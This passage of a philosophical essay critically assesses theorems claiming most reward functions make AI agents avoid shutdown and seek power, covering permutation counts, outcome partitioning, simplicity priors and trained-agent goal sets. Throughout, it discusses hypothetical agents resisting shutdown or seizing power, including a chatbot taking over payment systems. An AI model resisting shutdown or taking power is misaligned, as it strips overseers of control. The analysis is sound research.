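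Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a similar assumption in a different argument. They ask how much information about people's preferences a reward function must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. Their first theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Their second divides the outcomes into known cells and assumes that the true reward is constant within each cell and independent between cells. They doubt that rewards ever follow this pattern exactly, but use it to approximate the more plausible idea that similar outcomes have similar rewards.

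How outcomes are grouped into cells also affects the lower bound that Marklund and colleagues prove, which is larger when outcomes are harder to bring about. If a capable agent can reach no single outcome with an average probability above one in a million, the bound includes a factor of at least a million. If the agent can reach some cell with probability one in a hundred, the factor is at most 100. They argue that the factor might remain large after grouping, since similar outcomes in a deterministic environment may be attainable under the same conditions. If the outcomes in each cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, merging them does not change the factor.

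To model partial similarity, suppose that with probability q the agent gives all three death screens one shared reward, and otherwise gives each its own. All rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Death is then best with probability q/3 + 3(1 − q)/5, which is below 1/2 when q is above 3/8. This threshold rises with more death screens but never exceeds 3/4, so if q is above 3/4, survival is more likely than death to be best however many death screens there are. This seems like a reasonable way to develop the second reply, but it gives up the attempt to avoid a probability distribution. The distribution treats the death screens as a group, so it isn't symmetric between the five outcomes, and neither the orbit results nor Tarsney's apply to it.

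### The partition problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the partition problem for the principle of indifference. If the gardener, the butler and the cook are equally likely to be guilty, each has a probability of 1/3. Suppose we split the gardener's guilt into three cases, in which he used a knife, a rope or poison, but keep one case each for the butler and the cook. Treating the five cases as equally likely gives the gardener a probability of 3/5, although we have learned nothing new about him. These are the same fractions as for the single ghost and the three ghosts.

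Permutations remove the dependence on scale that the cube factory illustrated, but they only rearrange a given list, so they cannot determine whether two of its entries are really the same.

Allowing many distributions does not help either. Suppose a distribution is symmetric over the five Pac-Man outcomes and gives zero probability to all five having the same utility. If we merge the three death screens into one outcome, an agent that can choose its ghost values death as much as the best of the three screens. On average, the best of three is worth more than a single fruit, so the merged distribution isn't symmetric over the three remaining outcomes. Therefore, no distribution of Tarsney's kind on the longer list remains one after the merge.

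Unlike in the murder case, both counts of reward functions, four to two and 72 to 48, are correct for their own lists of outcomes. It would be a mistake to report either as what most goals favour without saying which outcomes the goals distinguish.

### First actions and final screens

The count can also change when rewards are assigned to a different kind of thing, such as actions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can start by moving up, down, left or right, or by jumping. Turner and Tadepalli first suppose that each action has its own immediate reward and that the agent picks the action with the highest reward. Four of the five actions do not climb down the ladder, so the agent is 4-fold retargetable away from climbing down. If the five rewards are different, climbing down is best in 24 of their 120 permutations and another action is best in the other 96.

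Now suppose that the player will die unless it climbs down. If the rewards belong to first actions, the count stays the same, so four times as many settings lead to death as to survival. If the rewards belong to the screens the player can reach later, the result reverses. Climbing down is the only way to keep most of those screens available, so it is optimal for most reward functions. For example, suppose the player can reach 100 final screens by surviving, and each of the four fatal actions leads to its own death screen. If the rewards are all different, an agent that maximizes the reward of the final screen climbs down in 100 cases for every 4 in which it doesn't.

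These counts don't contradict each other, because they describe agents that make decisions in different ways. One agent is given a number for each button and ignores the consequences, while the other is given a number for each final screen and works out which buttons lead there. Which count applies depends on how the agent works, and someone who knows that doesn't need to appeal to ignorance of its goals to choose between the counts. Turner and Tadepalli say their results are not worrying for agents that designers can redirect only between actions, but add that such agents also seem less useful. That seems right, since the designer must already know how to get the result to tell an agent which button to press.

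Even the count of actions depends on how we divide them up. If "climb down" and "do anything else" each have one reward, the four-to-one majority becomes an even split.

### Rewards on whole histories

Suppose an agent has two buttons, left and right, and presses one of them at each of three steps. Pressing left at the first step shuts it down, after which its screen stays blank and its later presses have no effect. Pressing right keeps it running, and from then on its screen shows the button it last pressed. There are three natural ways to list the outcomes:

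- **Actions and observations together:** four histories begin with shutdown, because the agent can still press either button at each of the two remaining steps. Four others begin with staying on.
- **Observations alone:** there is one history of blank screens and four in which the screen stays on.
- **The final observation:** there is one blank screen and two others.

Under the first list, shutdown and staying on tie exactly. Each history that begins with shutdown has a partner that begins with staying on and has the same two later presses. Swapping the rewards within all four pairs turns every reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, and vice versa, so every orbit is evenly divided. If the eight rewards are all different, each choice is best in 20,160 of the 40,320 permutations. Staying on has a majority of four to one under the second list and two to one under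 the third.

The gap between the counts for staying on and shutting down can widen as the task gets longer. With ten steps, each option has 512 histories of actions and observations. Staying on leads 512 to one if only observations matter, and two to one if only the final observation matters. Turner reached the same conclusions in 2021. He found no tendency to seek power when utilities depend on actions and observations together, a strong one when they depend on the history of observations, and a moderate one when they come from rewards on states.

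The tie in the first list is another case of duplication. The four shutdown histories differ only in which useless buttons the agent presses while its screen is blank, just as the three deaths in Pac-Man differ only in the name of the ghost. A reward function that doesn't depend on actions gives all four the same value. Swapping the value of one of them with that of a history that begins with staying on usually produces a function that does depend on actions, so the set of action-independent reward functions isn't closed under permutation.

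The count also depends on whether a shut-down agent is still treated as taking actions. If histories end at shutdown, there is only one shutdown history, and the four-to-one majority returns.

Ofer, a commenter whom Turner quotes, gives a more realistic version of the problem. Suppose a student records every action they take in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, no two courses of action lead to the same state, and the environment becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere. All states then have the same POWER if rewards are independent.

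The discussion beneath the forum version of Turner's essay, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, applies this to a sales chatbot. The state is all the text the chatbot and the customer have written, including anything the chatbot sends after the customer closes the browser window. Turner agrees that most reward functions have no common tendency in this model.

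The commenter replies that a chatbot rewarded for the customer's payments might still do best by taking over the computers that record them. Turner answers that this concerns one reward function, while instrumental convergence is a claim about most of them. Both points can be true, since an even split among the listed reward functions doesn't make a particular agent safe.

The commenter also accepts that the blog argument doesn't apply if an agent can lose its ability to influence the environment, as Pac-Man does when he dies, because the tree then no longer branches equally everywhere. Whether the same is true of a shut-down AI system depends on whether the model lets it keep choosing actions that have no effect.

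### Do the environment's dynamics fix the states?

Turner's essay defends the theorems against the charge that the choice of states and actions is subjective. A trained policy takes in an observation and puts out an action, so its designers must choose how to encode both, for example as game screens and button numbers. The environment then determines what follows each action. If the next observation depends only on the current one and the action, the result is an MDP with a definite set of states. So anyone who says that the ghost in Pac-Man is really 5 googolplex states is making a checkable claim about the agent's encoding, and the claim is false. It would also imply that designers could write reward functions that distinguish all those states.

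An agent's encoding determines its list of states, so a critic analysing that agent can't split or merge them at will. For example, the agent either receives the ghost's name or it doesn't. This is a stronger answer than the murder case allows, because a crime doesn't come with a fixed list of suspects.

But the defence doesn't cover Dreamland, where designers add real states to the environment that the agent can observe, so the theorem applies to the larger list of states. It also doesn't help when the question is about AI systems that nobody has built yet. One commenter wrote that the subjectivity then comes from the choice of interface, and gave the example of encoding Pac-Man with three states: the start, the red ghost and "live-happily-ever-after". Under this encoding, survival is the best choice no more often than death.

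The commenter nonetheless expects reasonable encodings to agree, because designers want few states for simplicity and many for performance, which rules out both the three-state version and the one with the blog. Turner replies that no single encoding has to be correct. One can take each encoding that designers might use, choose a distribution of reward functions for it, and see what the theory predicts. Turner finds it plausible that the encoding makes little difference in practice, but doesn't claim that it does.

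The small Pac-Man game shows that the choice of states can matter, since showing the ghost's name on the game-over screen is an ordinary design choice and reverses the majority. Larger majorities are harder to reverse. If Pac-Man can reach 3,000 different endings by surviving and only one by dying at once, splitting his death into three states still leaves a majority of 1,000 to one. A tie would require 3,000 copies of death that he could choose between. The ratio n in Turner and Tadepalli's theorems therefore also measures how much duplication a result can withstand. A large n doesn't protect a result when rewards are defined on full histories, because the number of copies grows with every step the agent takes after shutdown.

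Considering each encoding in turn also requires someone to judge how likely each encoding is and which reward functions are likely under it. Turner is right that the prediction leaves no room for subjective choice once we supply those beliefs, but the definitions based on permutation were supposed to make such beliefs unnecessary.

### Permuting feature weights

Designers usually reward features of a situation, such as the items a player holds in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so one could permute the weights of the features instead of the rewards of the states. Suppose the reward in Pac-Man depends on three features: whether a ghost caught him, whether he got the cherry and whether he got the apple. The three death screens have the same features, so they always get the same reward. Swapping the weights of "caught" and "cherry" gives another function of the same form, so the second condition for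 retargetability holds. Survival is again best in four of the six permutations, however many death screens the game has.

Defining reward over features is probably the best response to duplication, because there is a record of which features the designers used. The agent doesn't have to work out that two states are alike, since states with the same features get the same reward. Irrelevant details, such as the text of an unread blog, are also left out unless someone chooses to reward them.

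However, the result now depends on which features are listed. If each ghost's name is a separate feature, death regains its three-to-two majority. If there are features for the fruits but none for being caught, dying is worth 0. With weights of −1 and −2 on the fruits, Pac-Man should then die under both permutations, so survival no longer has a majority in every orbit. If the game's usual score is the only feature, its weight can't be swapped with another. A positive weight and a negative weight on the score are then in separate orbits of one member each, so permuting weights gives no way to compare them.

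Features can also fail to match the structure of the environment. Suppose a robot can go left to a point with coordinates (−1, −1), or right to any of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If each of the four points has its own reward, going right has a majority of three to one. Now let the reward be a weighted sum of the two coordinates, with weights of −1 and −2. Going left earns 3 and going right earns at most −1, and swapping the weights changes neither number. Both reward functions in this orbit therefore favour going left, even though there are more points on the right.

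## Whether all permutations of a reward function are equally likely

Even if people agree on a list of outcomes, counting reward functions is not enough to predict what an agent will do. The share of permutations that favor a behavior would give the odds of that behavior if someone picked a permutation at random, but nobody chooses reward functions that way. In a footnote to their definition of "most", Turner and colleagues acknowledge that it gives every member of an orbit the same weight, although people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

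The theorems' definition of "most" also covers probability distributions over reward functions, but the permutations of a distribution need not be equally plausible either. Someone who is 90% sure that Pac-Man values only being caught by the ghost may have good evidence for this, and has no reason to abandon the belief just because most permutations of their distribution favour survival.

### When a majority survives unequal weights

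The theorems can tolerate some inequality. Suppose a procedure is n-fold retargetable from a smaller set of outcomes A to a larger set B, so that each setting favouring A has n permuted versions, or images, that favour B, and no two images coincide. Give each setting a weight proportional to its probability, and suppose that no image is more than k times less likely than the setting it came from. Then the settings that favour B have at least n/k times the weight of those that favour A:

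1. Each of the n images has at least 1/k of the original's weight, so together they have at least n/k times that weight.
2. No image belongs to two originals, so adding up over all the settings that favour A counts no image twice. The images alone therefore have at least n/k times the total weight of those settings.

With equal weights, k is 1 and the result is the usual majority of n to one. B is guaranteed a majority as long as k is smaller than n. Ignoring ties, B has at least n/(n + k) of the weight. The argument also works for continuous distributions, with probability density in place of weight, because permuting rewards doesn't change volumes.

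In an example from Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, a shopper can go to a local store that sells books and video games, or to a supermarket that sells food, plants, cleaning supplies and tools. The shopper goes wherever their favourite of the six items is sold, so the likely destination depends on how likely each item is to be the favourite. The supermarket's four items contain two separate copies of the store's set of two, so n is 2. If every item is equally likely to be the favourite, the shopper is twice as likely to go to the supermarket as to the store.

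Now suppose books are 1.5 times as likely to be the favourite as any other item. Then k is 1.5, and the condition guarantees odds of at least 4 to 3 in favour of the supermarket. The actual odds are 4 to 2.5, so the supermarket is still more likely. But if we know the shopper well, and books are ten times as likely as any other item, the guaranteed odds fall to 1 to 5. The actual odds are 4 to 11, and the local store is the better prediction. As Shah points out, it matters little that a permutation turns a book lover into a food lover if we have good reason to think the shopper is a book lover.

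The larger the majority, the more the probabilities of a reward function's permutations can differ without overturning it. If Pac-Man can reach 3,000 endings by surviving and only one by dying immediately, the functions that favour survival remain the majority unless some functions that favour death are at least 3,000 times as likely as some of their permuted versions.

The condition can also be too pessimistic, because it treats every image as if it were the least likely one, when only the images' total weight matters. In the small Pac-Man game, suppose designers make the cherry the best outcome a tenth as often as the ghost or the apple. Then k is 10 and n is 2, which guarantees very little, but the ghost functions have a combined weight of 2 and the fruit functions have 2.2, so survival is still slightly favored. If designers never make the cherry best, the two weights are equal. Excluding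 a function means giving it a weight of zero, and Krakovna and Kramár's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* does this with goals that an agent's training rules out.

Some distributions have no finite k. If the fruits' rewards and the cube of the ghost's reward are all uniform, the density of a reward function is proportional to the square of the ghost's reward. Swapping a high ghost reward with a fruit's reward near zero can therefore make the function less likely by an arbitrarily large factor. The condition gives no guarantee in this case, and death is the more likely choice, with probability 3/5.

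### Designers who aim at a good reward function

In their closing discussion, Turner and colleagues say that without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to reward power-seeking in the environments their theorems cover. They acknowledge that we do have prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they say it may still be hard to specify members of an orbit that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

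Knowing what designers want can strengthen a majority or weaken it. Designers of a Pac-Man player want it to survive, so their efforts add to the weight on survival. Designers of a useful robot also want it to do some work before it shuts down. The worrying cases are those where an agent keeps its options open by resisting people. Designers' efforts go against the majority in those cases, so the risk depends on how often they succeed.

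The theorems address only part of that question. They can show that harmless reward functions are a small minority of an orbit. In a 2021 AXRP interview, Turner made the stronger claim that only "a very small set of objective functions" would avoid catastrophe if an agent maximized over outcomes. But belonging to a small set doesn't always make something unlikely to be selected. For example, people usually dial a telephone number correctly, even though only one of the ten billion ten-digit numbers reaches the telephone they want.

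The probability of a harmful agent can depend mostly on how reliable its designers are. Suppose they aim at a harmless reward function and get it with probability p, and otherwise get a random member of its orbit. If harmful functions outnumber harmless ones in the orbit by 1,000 to one and p is 0.9, the agent is harmful with probability 0.0999. At a million to one, the probability is still just under 0.1. Once the ratio is large, increasing it hardly matters, and the agent is more likely than not to be harmful only if the designers fail more than half the time. A one-in-ten chance of a harmful agent may still be far too high.

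The model assumes that a mistake is equally likely to produce any permutation, which is doubtful. Turner has suggested that a permutation can be seen as a way to misspecify a reward, and considered this view often, but not always, reasonable. Known mistakes tend to have more structure. Thorstad describes a system that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick, and it learned to turn the brick upright instead. The faulty reward function isn't a permutation of the intended one, because it still gives a high reward for stacking the bricks and adds a high reward for something else. Errors of this kind stay close to what the designers wanted, and whether they favour power depends on which extra outcomes are rewarded, which we can't learn by counting permutations.

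### A preference for simple reward functions

Even without knowing what designers want, we might expect simple goals to be more likely than complicated ones. We can make "simple" precise by defining a reward function's complexity as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it in a chosen programming language. A simplicity prior is a probability distribution, chosen before seeing any evidence, that halves a function's weight for each additional bit, so a function that takes ten more bits to describe is about a thousand times less likely.

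A simple permutation cannot make a reward function much more complex, because a program can print the original function and then rearrange it. If describing the permutation takes b bits and joining the two steps takes c bits, the permuted function is at most b + c bits more complex than the original. It is therefore at most 2^(b + c) times less likely, which gives a value for k.

Simple reward functions are not all safe. If a short program produces a reward function under which an agent accepts shutdown, and a simple permutation turns that function into one under which the agent resists, then a fairly short program also produces the second function.

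But it doesn't follow that resisting is more likely. It's difficult to make up for a large k by using many permutations, because a program has to specify which permutation it uses, and the more permutations there are to choose from, the longer their descriptions must be. Kraft's inequality, a standard result about codes, makes this exact. If no description is the beginning of another, so that a computer can tell where each one ends, then the sum of 1/2^b over all the descriptions, where b is the length of each, is at most 1. This is because a sequence of 0s and 1s produced by tossing a coin begins with a particular description of length b with probability 1/2^b. The sequence can't begin with two of the descriptions, so their probabilities add up to at most 1.

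Together, the images of a reward function are guaranteed the original's weight multiplied by the sum of 1/2^(b + c) over the permutations, where b is the number of bits used to describe each permutation and c is the number needed to join the two steps. By Kraft's inequality, this sum is at most 1/2^c. For example, 10 bits are enough to distinguish 1,024 permutations. If c is zero, each image then has at least 1/1,024 of the original's weight, and all 1,024 images together are guaranteed only as much weight as the original. Using about a million permutations takes 20 bits each and gives the same total. If c is 20, the guaranteed total falls to about a millionth of the original's weight. This method therefore cannot guarantee the images a majority, however many permutations there are.

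The bound may be far too low in a particular case. "Reward only the ghost" and "reward only the cherry" look equally simple, and if they are, they have equal weight. But a simplicity prior can also reverse a very large majority. In the version of Pac-Man with 3,000 surviving endings and one death, consider the reward functions that give 1 to one of these outcomes and 0 to everything else. If a language uses 12 bits to name each outcome, all 3,001 functions have the same weight, and the odds are 3,000 to one that the best outcome is a surviving one. Suppose instead that the language has a special one-bit name for death and uses 13 bits for each of the other endings. Death then has a weight of 1/2 and the surviving endings together have 3,000/8,192, or about 0.37, so death is the best outcome with probability 0.58.

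The second language isn't especially contrived, since "game over" is an obvious concept to give a short name. Changing the language changes the complexity of any function by at most a fixed number of bits, so mathematicians often ignore the choice of language. Here, though, a 12-bit difference is enough to cancel a majority of 3,000 to one.

### Turner and commenters on simplicity

Turner gave a bound of the same kind for a single permutation. Under a simplicity prior, the reward functions that make seeking power optimal have at least 1/2^(b + c) times the probability of those that make a particular alternative optimal. The bound becomes weaker as environments become more complex, because a program that searches for a suitable permutation needs a description of the environment, and the length of that description counts toward b + c. Turner at first claimed that one value of b + c would do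 for all environments, because the search program could be short, but later corrected this. If we treat the environment as known, its description adds no length, but Kraft's inequality still applies.

Turner also admitted that the bound is low: about 1/33,000 even if b + c were only 15 bits. But Turner expected the true probability to be much higher, partly because many different permutations would each add to it, and partly because a power-seeking function can have a short description that doesn't involve permuting anything. Kraft's inequality limits what the extra permutations can guarantee, since they can at best make power-seeking as likely as the alternative. The second reason seems stronger, but it depends on the particular environment and language, so it needs separate evidence.

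Shah and a commenter had a similar exchange. Shah first suggested that each reward function that doesn't favour seeking power has N counterparts that do, each more complex by at most a small constant. The commenter replied that picking out one of N counterparts takes about log₂ N bits, which makes each about N times less likely and cancels the advantage of having N of them. Shah accepted this and claimed only that power-seeking would be at worst a little less probable than the alternative. The commenter then pointed out that the "small constant" has to include a description of the environment and of the test for suitable permutations. That could easily take more than 100 bits, in which case the probability that the proof guarantees each counterpart would be less than 1/2^100 of the original's. Shah withdrew the original claim, though the commenter noted that the real probabilities could still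 be higher.

Another commenter made a more promising comparison, between power-seeking functions and functions that capture what people want. Suppose the simplest reward function of any kind is 20 bits simpler than the simplest one that matches human values, and that permuting it to favour power adds 15 bits. Then some power-seeking function is at least 5 bits simpler than any function that matches human values, and so at least 32 times as likely as any single one of them. The argument doesn't depend on power-seeking functions being a majority. Turner found the conclusion plausible but wasn't sure that the argument worked. One problem is that the simplest reward function is probably a constant, and permuting a constant changes nothing. The commenter suggested starting from the simplest function that isn't indifferent between seeking power and not seeking it. That seems to fix the problem,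 but the conclusion depends entirely on the numbers of bits, which are guesses.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad objects that talk of permutations is "motivationally inert". His agent in the two-room environment that values shutdown most will shut itself down, whatever most permutations of its reward function favour. He therefore takes the theorems to be about agents that might easily have existed instead. On this reading, the agent values shutdown only by luck. If its designers had built it slightly differently, or trained it in a slightly different environment, it could easily have had another permutation of its reward function. Designers who train many such agents should therefore expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

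Thorstad doubts that an agent could so easily have had a permuted reward function. He imagines having to choose between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one with different parents or a different upbringing. Some people may have the swapped values, but he thinks his own are not just good luck.

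If he could also blackmail or murder her, he might value the four outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. A crime is the best choice in 18 of the 24 permutations of these values, up from half when there was only one possible crime, but he is no more likely to commit a crime than before.

In terms of the n/k condition, Thorstad is saying that k rises with n. Suppose the probability that a person has criminal values is one in a thousand. If robbery is the only crime available, n is 1 and k is 999. If there are three crimes, each equally likely to be the favourite, n is 3 and k is 2,997, so n/k is unchanged.

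This assumes that the total probability of having bad values stays the same as the number of bad outcomes grows. That is reasonable for people, because caring about the old lady rules out every crime against her. It is less reasonable if each bad outcome is a separate opportunity for a mistake. Suppose designers assign a reward to each outcome by hand, and have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of rating each harmful outcome too highly. With 1,000 harmful outcomes, the probability of at least one such mistake is about 63%. The number of bad outcomes then matters a great deal, though not in the way that an orbit count suggests. So the disagreement is partly about whether agents get their values from a few general principles or from many separate judgements.

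Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent to be more like the person. He argues that it could conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity even if its moral learning and training data were far from perfect. He also says that the claim about luck is hard to assess in Turner and colleagues' model, which doesn't include learning or training. He concludes that predicting a particular agent's behaviour from a claim about "most value functions" requires further assumptions about how that agent learns.

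### Ignorance, alignment and even odds

One reply is that we may know much less about a new kind of AI system than about a passer-by. Tarsney's reason for treating all permutations as equally likely is total ignorance of the agent's final goals.

Few people are that ignorant about a system they have built, so Tarsney doesn't rest the practical argument on ignorance alone. He describes two further premises. One is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goals. The other is that it is hard to give an agent the intended values, or at least to be confident before deployment that we have done so. If most goals favour seeking power, these premises suggest that we shouldn't be *extremely* confident before deployment that a new agent won't seek it.

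That conclusion is much weaker than the claim that the agent will probably seek power, and it doesn't need equal weights. Suppose n is 3,000, and a reward function under which the agent accepts shutdown is up to k = 300,000 times as likely as any of its images. The images may no longer have most of the weight, but they still have at least 3,000/303,000 of it, or about 1%. For a sufficiently dangerous agent, a 1% chance may be too high. But the reply works only if k has a limit like this, and Thorstad's example is meant to show that k can keep growing as the list of harmful outcomes gets longer.

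Thorstad also disputes the premise about alignment. He accepts that designers will sometimes reward the wrong thing, and that trained systems will sometimes carry the wrong goal into new situations, but he doubts that these errors will be large enough to disempower humanity. As evidence, he told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds.

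This is some evidence that the systems understand instructions better than the classic examples assume. But one conversation about an imaginary case shows only that the model could recognise an unacceptable answer, not what it would do if it had the opportunity or how likely other goals were to emerge from its training. Tarsney doesn't defend the premise, and says it is unclear whether reliable alignment will be hard.

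Tarsney also suggests that exact probabilities matter less than the argument over majorities implies, because a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will tend to seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". If so, it makes little practical difference whether a theorem establishes a two-to-one majority, a million-to-one majority, or a tie.

But Tarsney doesn't claim that the chance really is 50/50. He doesn't argue that the goals of future AI systems will be anything close to random, and he allows that the systems may predictably have values that make them unlikely to seek power, or harmless if they get it. The theorems imply even odds only if something like symmetry holds, which Thorstad denies. Tarsney most wants to know how likely an agent is to seek power when it will probably fail and failure would leave it worse off. Answering that requires a well-supported probability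 distribution over goals, which he leaves to future work.

Tarsney and Thorstad are not quite answering each other. Tarsney's 2025 paper cites Thorstad's 2024 working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, but doesn't discuss the example of the old lady. In *The Veto Variable*, dated August 2026, Aaron Clark tries to do without any distribution over goals. He argues that, for almost any goal, an agent that regards its goal as settled has something to lose from people's power to override it. He concedes that this establishes an incentive but not how strong it is.

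## From counted reward functions to trained agents

If we knew how likely each permutation of a reward function was, the theorems would give us odds for reward functions. Odds for trained agents would take four more claims, which have very different levels of support:

- An agent that learns from a reward function ends up pursuing that function. The early theorems are relevant to trained agents only if something like this is true, and Turner now thinks it is usually false.
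- Avoiding shutdown is best for most of the goals that fit an agent's training, and not only for most goals overall. Krakovna and Kramár proved a version of this in a simplified model.
- The results carry over from small, fully visible environments and ideal choices to real ones. Turner and Tadepalli removed the need for ideal choices, but the only learning method for which they gave a full proof is a very simple one.
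- An agent that avoids shutdown will also take power from people. Turner and colleagues offer something close to this as a conjecture.

### Reward and what an agent pursues

The optimal-policy theorems describe an agent that maximizes a given reward function. Reinforcement learning usually uses the reward instead to adjust the agent's network, making actions that led to high reward more likely in similar situations. The trained agent may not represent the reward at all.

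In 2022 Turner argued that trained agents do not, in general, pursue reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts litter in a bin. The robot's network is processing litter and bins at that moment, so training strengthens whatever made it find the litter and pick it up. The robot has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, so it needn't come to want the button pressed. If it later learns what the button does, it may even have a reason not to press it, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of collecting litter.

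Turner argues that selecting agents for high scores doesn't particularly favour agents that want high scores, because it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with a high score. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one around, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their main aim.

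Turner limited the argument to training methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning, and has since qualified it. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that language models may pick up thoughts about reward from text before reinforcement learning starts, and that reinforcement learning could then strengthen those thoughts. A training method that doesn't plan can also produce a network that does, possibly with reward as its aim. So we probably have to study each system to find out whether it pursues its reward.

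Counting the reward functions that favour survival doesn't tell us what an agent will do if it pursues something other than reward. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a 2019 essay he wrote with Logan Riggs to explain the first theorems. He called the essay "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and its picture of reward functions "cripplingly unrealistic". He has also said he regrets the thousands of hours spent on the power-seeking work.

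Turner still defends more of the 2022 paper. Its theorem can treat the reward function as a setting of the training process, so the agent doesn't have to want reward. For example, if rewarding a robot for binning litter trains it to collect litter, and rewarding it for shelving books trains it to shelve books, then changing the reward changes what the robot learns to do, however it works internally. Turner thinks the paper might therefore apply to realistic training, and that its results are also informative about agents that compare plans by some internal standard, such as how many diamonds each plan yields.

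But it still has to be true that real training methods are retargetable towards outcomes that require power. Turner and Tadepalli say only that retargetable methods "may" eventually produce agents that seek power over humans. Clark is similarly cautious in *The Veto Variable*, and treats it as an open empirical question whether today's leading systems internally represent shutdown as a cost.

### Goals that fit the training

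In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár assume that an agent learns a goal during training, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one its designers used. A reward function belongs to the "training-compatible goal set" if it makes the trained agent's action the best one in every state the agent visited during training.

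Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent gets reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the rewards the agent received. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramár then assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They put the agent in a new state, where one action always leads to shutdown and the others lead elsewhere. The agent visited none of these states in training and cannot return from them to any state it did visit. No state has a negative reward.

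In the optimal-policy theorems, "most" refers to a majority of all permutations of a reward function, but for trained agents it refers to a majority of only those permutations that fit the agent's training.

For example, suppose that in training the agent chose state A over state B, and that it must now choose between shutdown and two rooms. If the five rewards are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in some order, there are 120 permutations, and 60 of them fit the training because they give A a higher reward than B. Shutdown has the highest reward of the three new states in 20 of those 60, and a room does in the other 40. Without the training, the numbers would be 40 and 80 out of 120, which are the same proportions.

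The proof uses recurrent states, which an agent can visit again and again, and compares each one with shutdown:

1. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once. It can collect a recurrent state's reward many times, and V is the discounted number of visits. As the discount rate approaches 1, V grows without limit, so V is above 1 at any high enough discount rate.
2. Suppose shutdown is optimal. Its single payment is then at least V times the recurrent state's reward, so the shutdown state has the higher reward, unless every reward on offer is zero and all the choices tie.
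3. Swap the two rewards. The recurrent state now pays the higher reward more than once, and shutdown pays the lower reward once, so shutdown is no longer optimal. The new function still fits the training, because the swap affects only states that the agent never visited.
4. Swaps with different recurrent states put the high reward in different places, so they never produce the same function. If n recurrent states meet the condition in step 1, the choice is n-fold retargetable away from shutdown.

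By Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, reward functions that favor avoiding shutdown then outnumber those that favor shutdown by at least n to one in every orbit inside the compatible set. Krakovna and Kramár express this as a share of at least n/(n + 1).

The discount rate determines which states count. If the agent can stay in a room once it arrives, a room counts at a discount rate of 0.5 only if it is one step away. Rooms up to 22 steps away count at 0.9, and rooms up to 459 steps away count at 0.99.

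The count assumes only that two goals are equally likely if they differ only by a swap of unvisited states. This is weaker than assuming a uniform choice from the compatible set, which, as with the set of all reward functions, is impossible unless one imposes a maximum reward.

The proof also requires the new states to be unreachable during training, not just unvisited. Suppose the agent could have opened a door to one of the new rooms during training but never did. Only goals that make the door not worth opening would then fit the training, so a swap that gave the room a high reward could take a goal out of the set of goals that fit. This problem doesn't arise if training and the new situation take place in entirely separate levels of a game.

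Much of the tendency to avoid shutdown comes from the rule that shutdown gives its reward only once. Turner and colleagues instead let an agent collect a terminal state's reward at every later step. Suppose the only alternative to shutdown is to move to a room one step away and stay there, the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the discount rate is 0.9. Shutdown is then optimal with probability 50% if it gives its reward at every step, but 5% if it does so once.

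When shutdown gives a reward only once, the zero point of the reward scale also matters. If rewards are uniform between −1 and 0 instead, staying in the room accumulates losses, and shutdown is optimal with probability 95%. Krakovna and Kramár rule this out by assuming that rewards are not negative. That assumption may well exclude agents that receive a small penalty at every step to encourage speed. In Turner and colleagues' model, by contrast, subtracting 1 from every reward changes no decision, because every policy collects a reward at every step.

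The most important assumption is that the new situation shares no states with training. Training then doesn't limit the rewards of the new states, so the proportions don't change. Krakovna and Kramár call this a significant shift and would like later work to relax the assumption. If an agent's goal instead depended on features common to both situations, training could constrain how it values shutdown, and the swapped rewards might no longer be consistent with training.

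Turner's main objection is to the random choice of goal, and it draws on an experiment in which a network learned to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. Goals that fit this training can assign any rewards to mazes with the cheese elsewhere, including a reward only for reaching the bottom-left square. Very few of these goals would send the mouse towards the top right or the cheese, but the network tended to steer it towards both, roughly as Turner had predicted.

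Krakovna agreed that the compatible set doesn't predict an agent's behaviour in detail, but maintained that it can still predict a tendency to seek power. That seems possible, but the proof of the tendency depends on the same assumption that did badly in the mazes. If goals that favour shutdown are likelier than their swapped versions, the guaranteed majority shrinks, as it does for permutations in general. An agent that wants cheese may still avoid shutdown because it can't get cheese afterwards, but that prediction comes from knowing its goal, not from counting reward functions.

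### From small models to real settings

Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can see in full. They note that most real tasks are only partly visible, and that in large environments even policies that outperform people are rarely optimal. They still expect their main conclusions to generalize.

Hidden information can remove a majority by turning a certain outcome into a gamble. If Pac-Man can reach the fruits only through two doors, and can't tell which leads to the cherry and which to the apple, surviving is worth the average of the two fruits' rewards. When the rewards for dying, the cherry and the apple are 10, 6 and 0 in some order, dying is best in four of the six permutations. When they are 10, 4 and 0, surviving is best in four, so neither dying nor surviving is best for a majority of every orbit.

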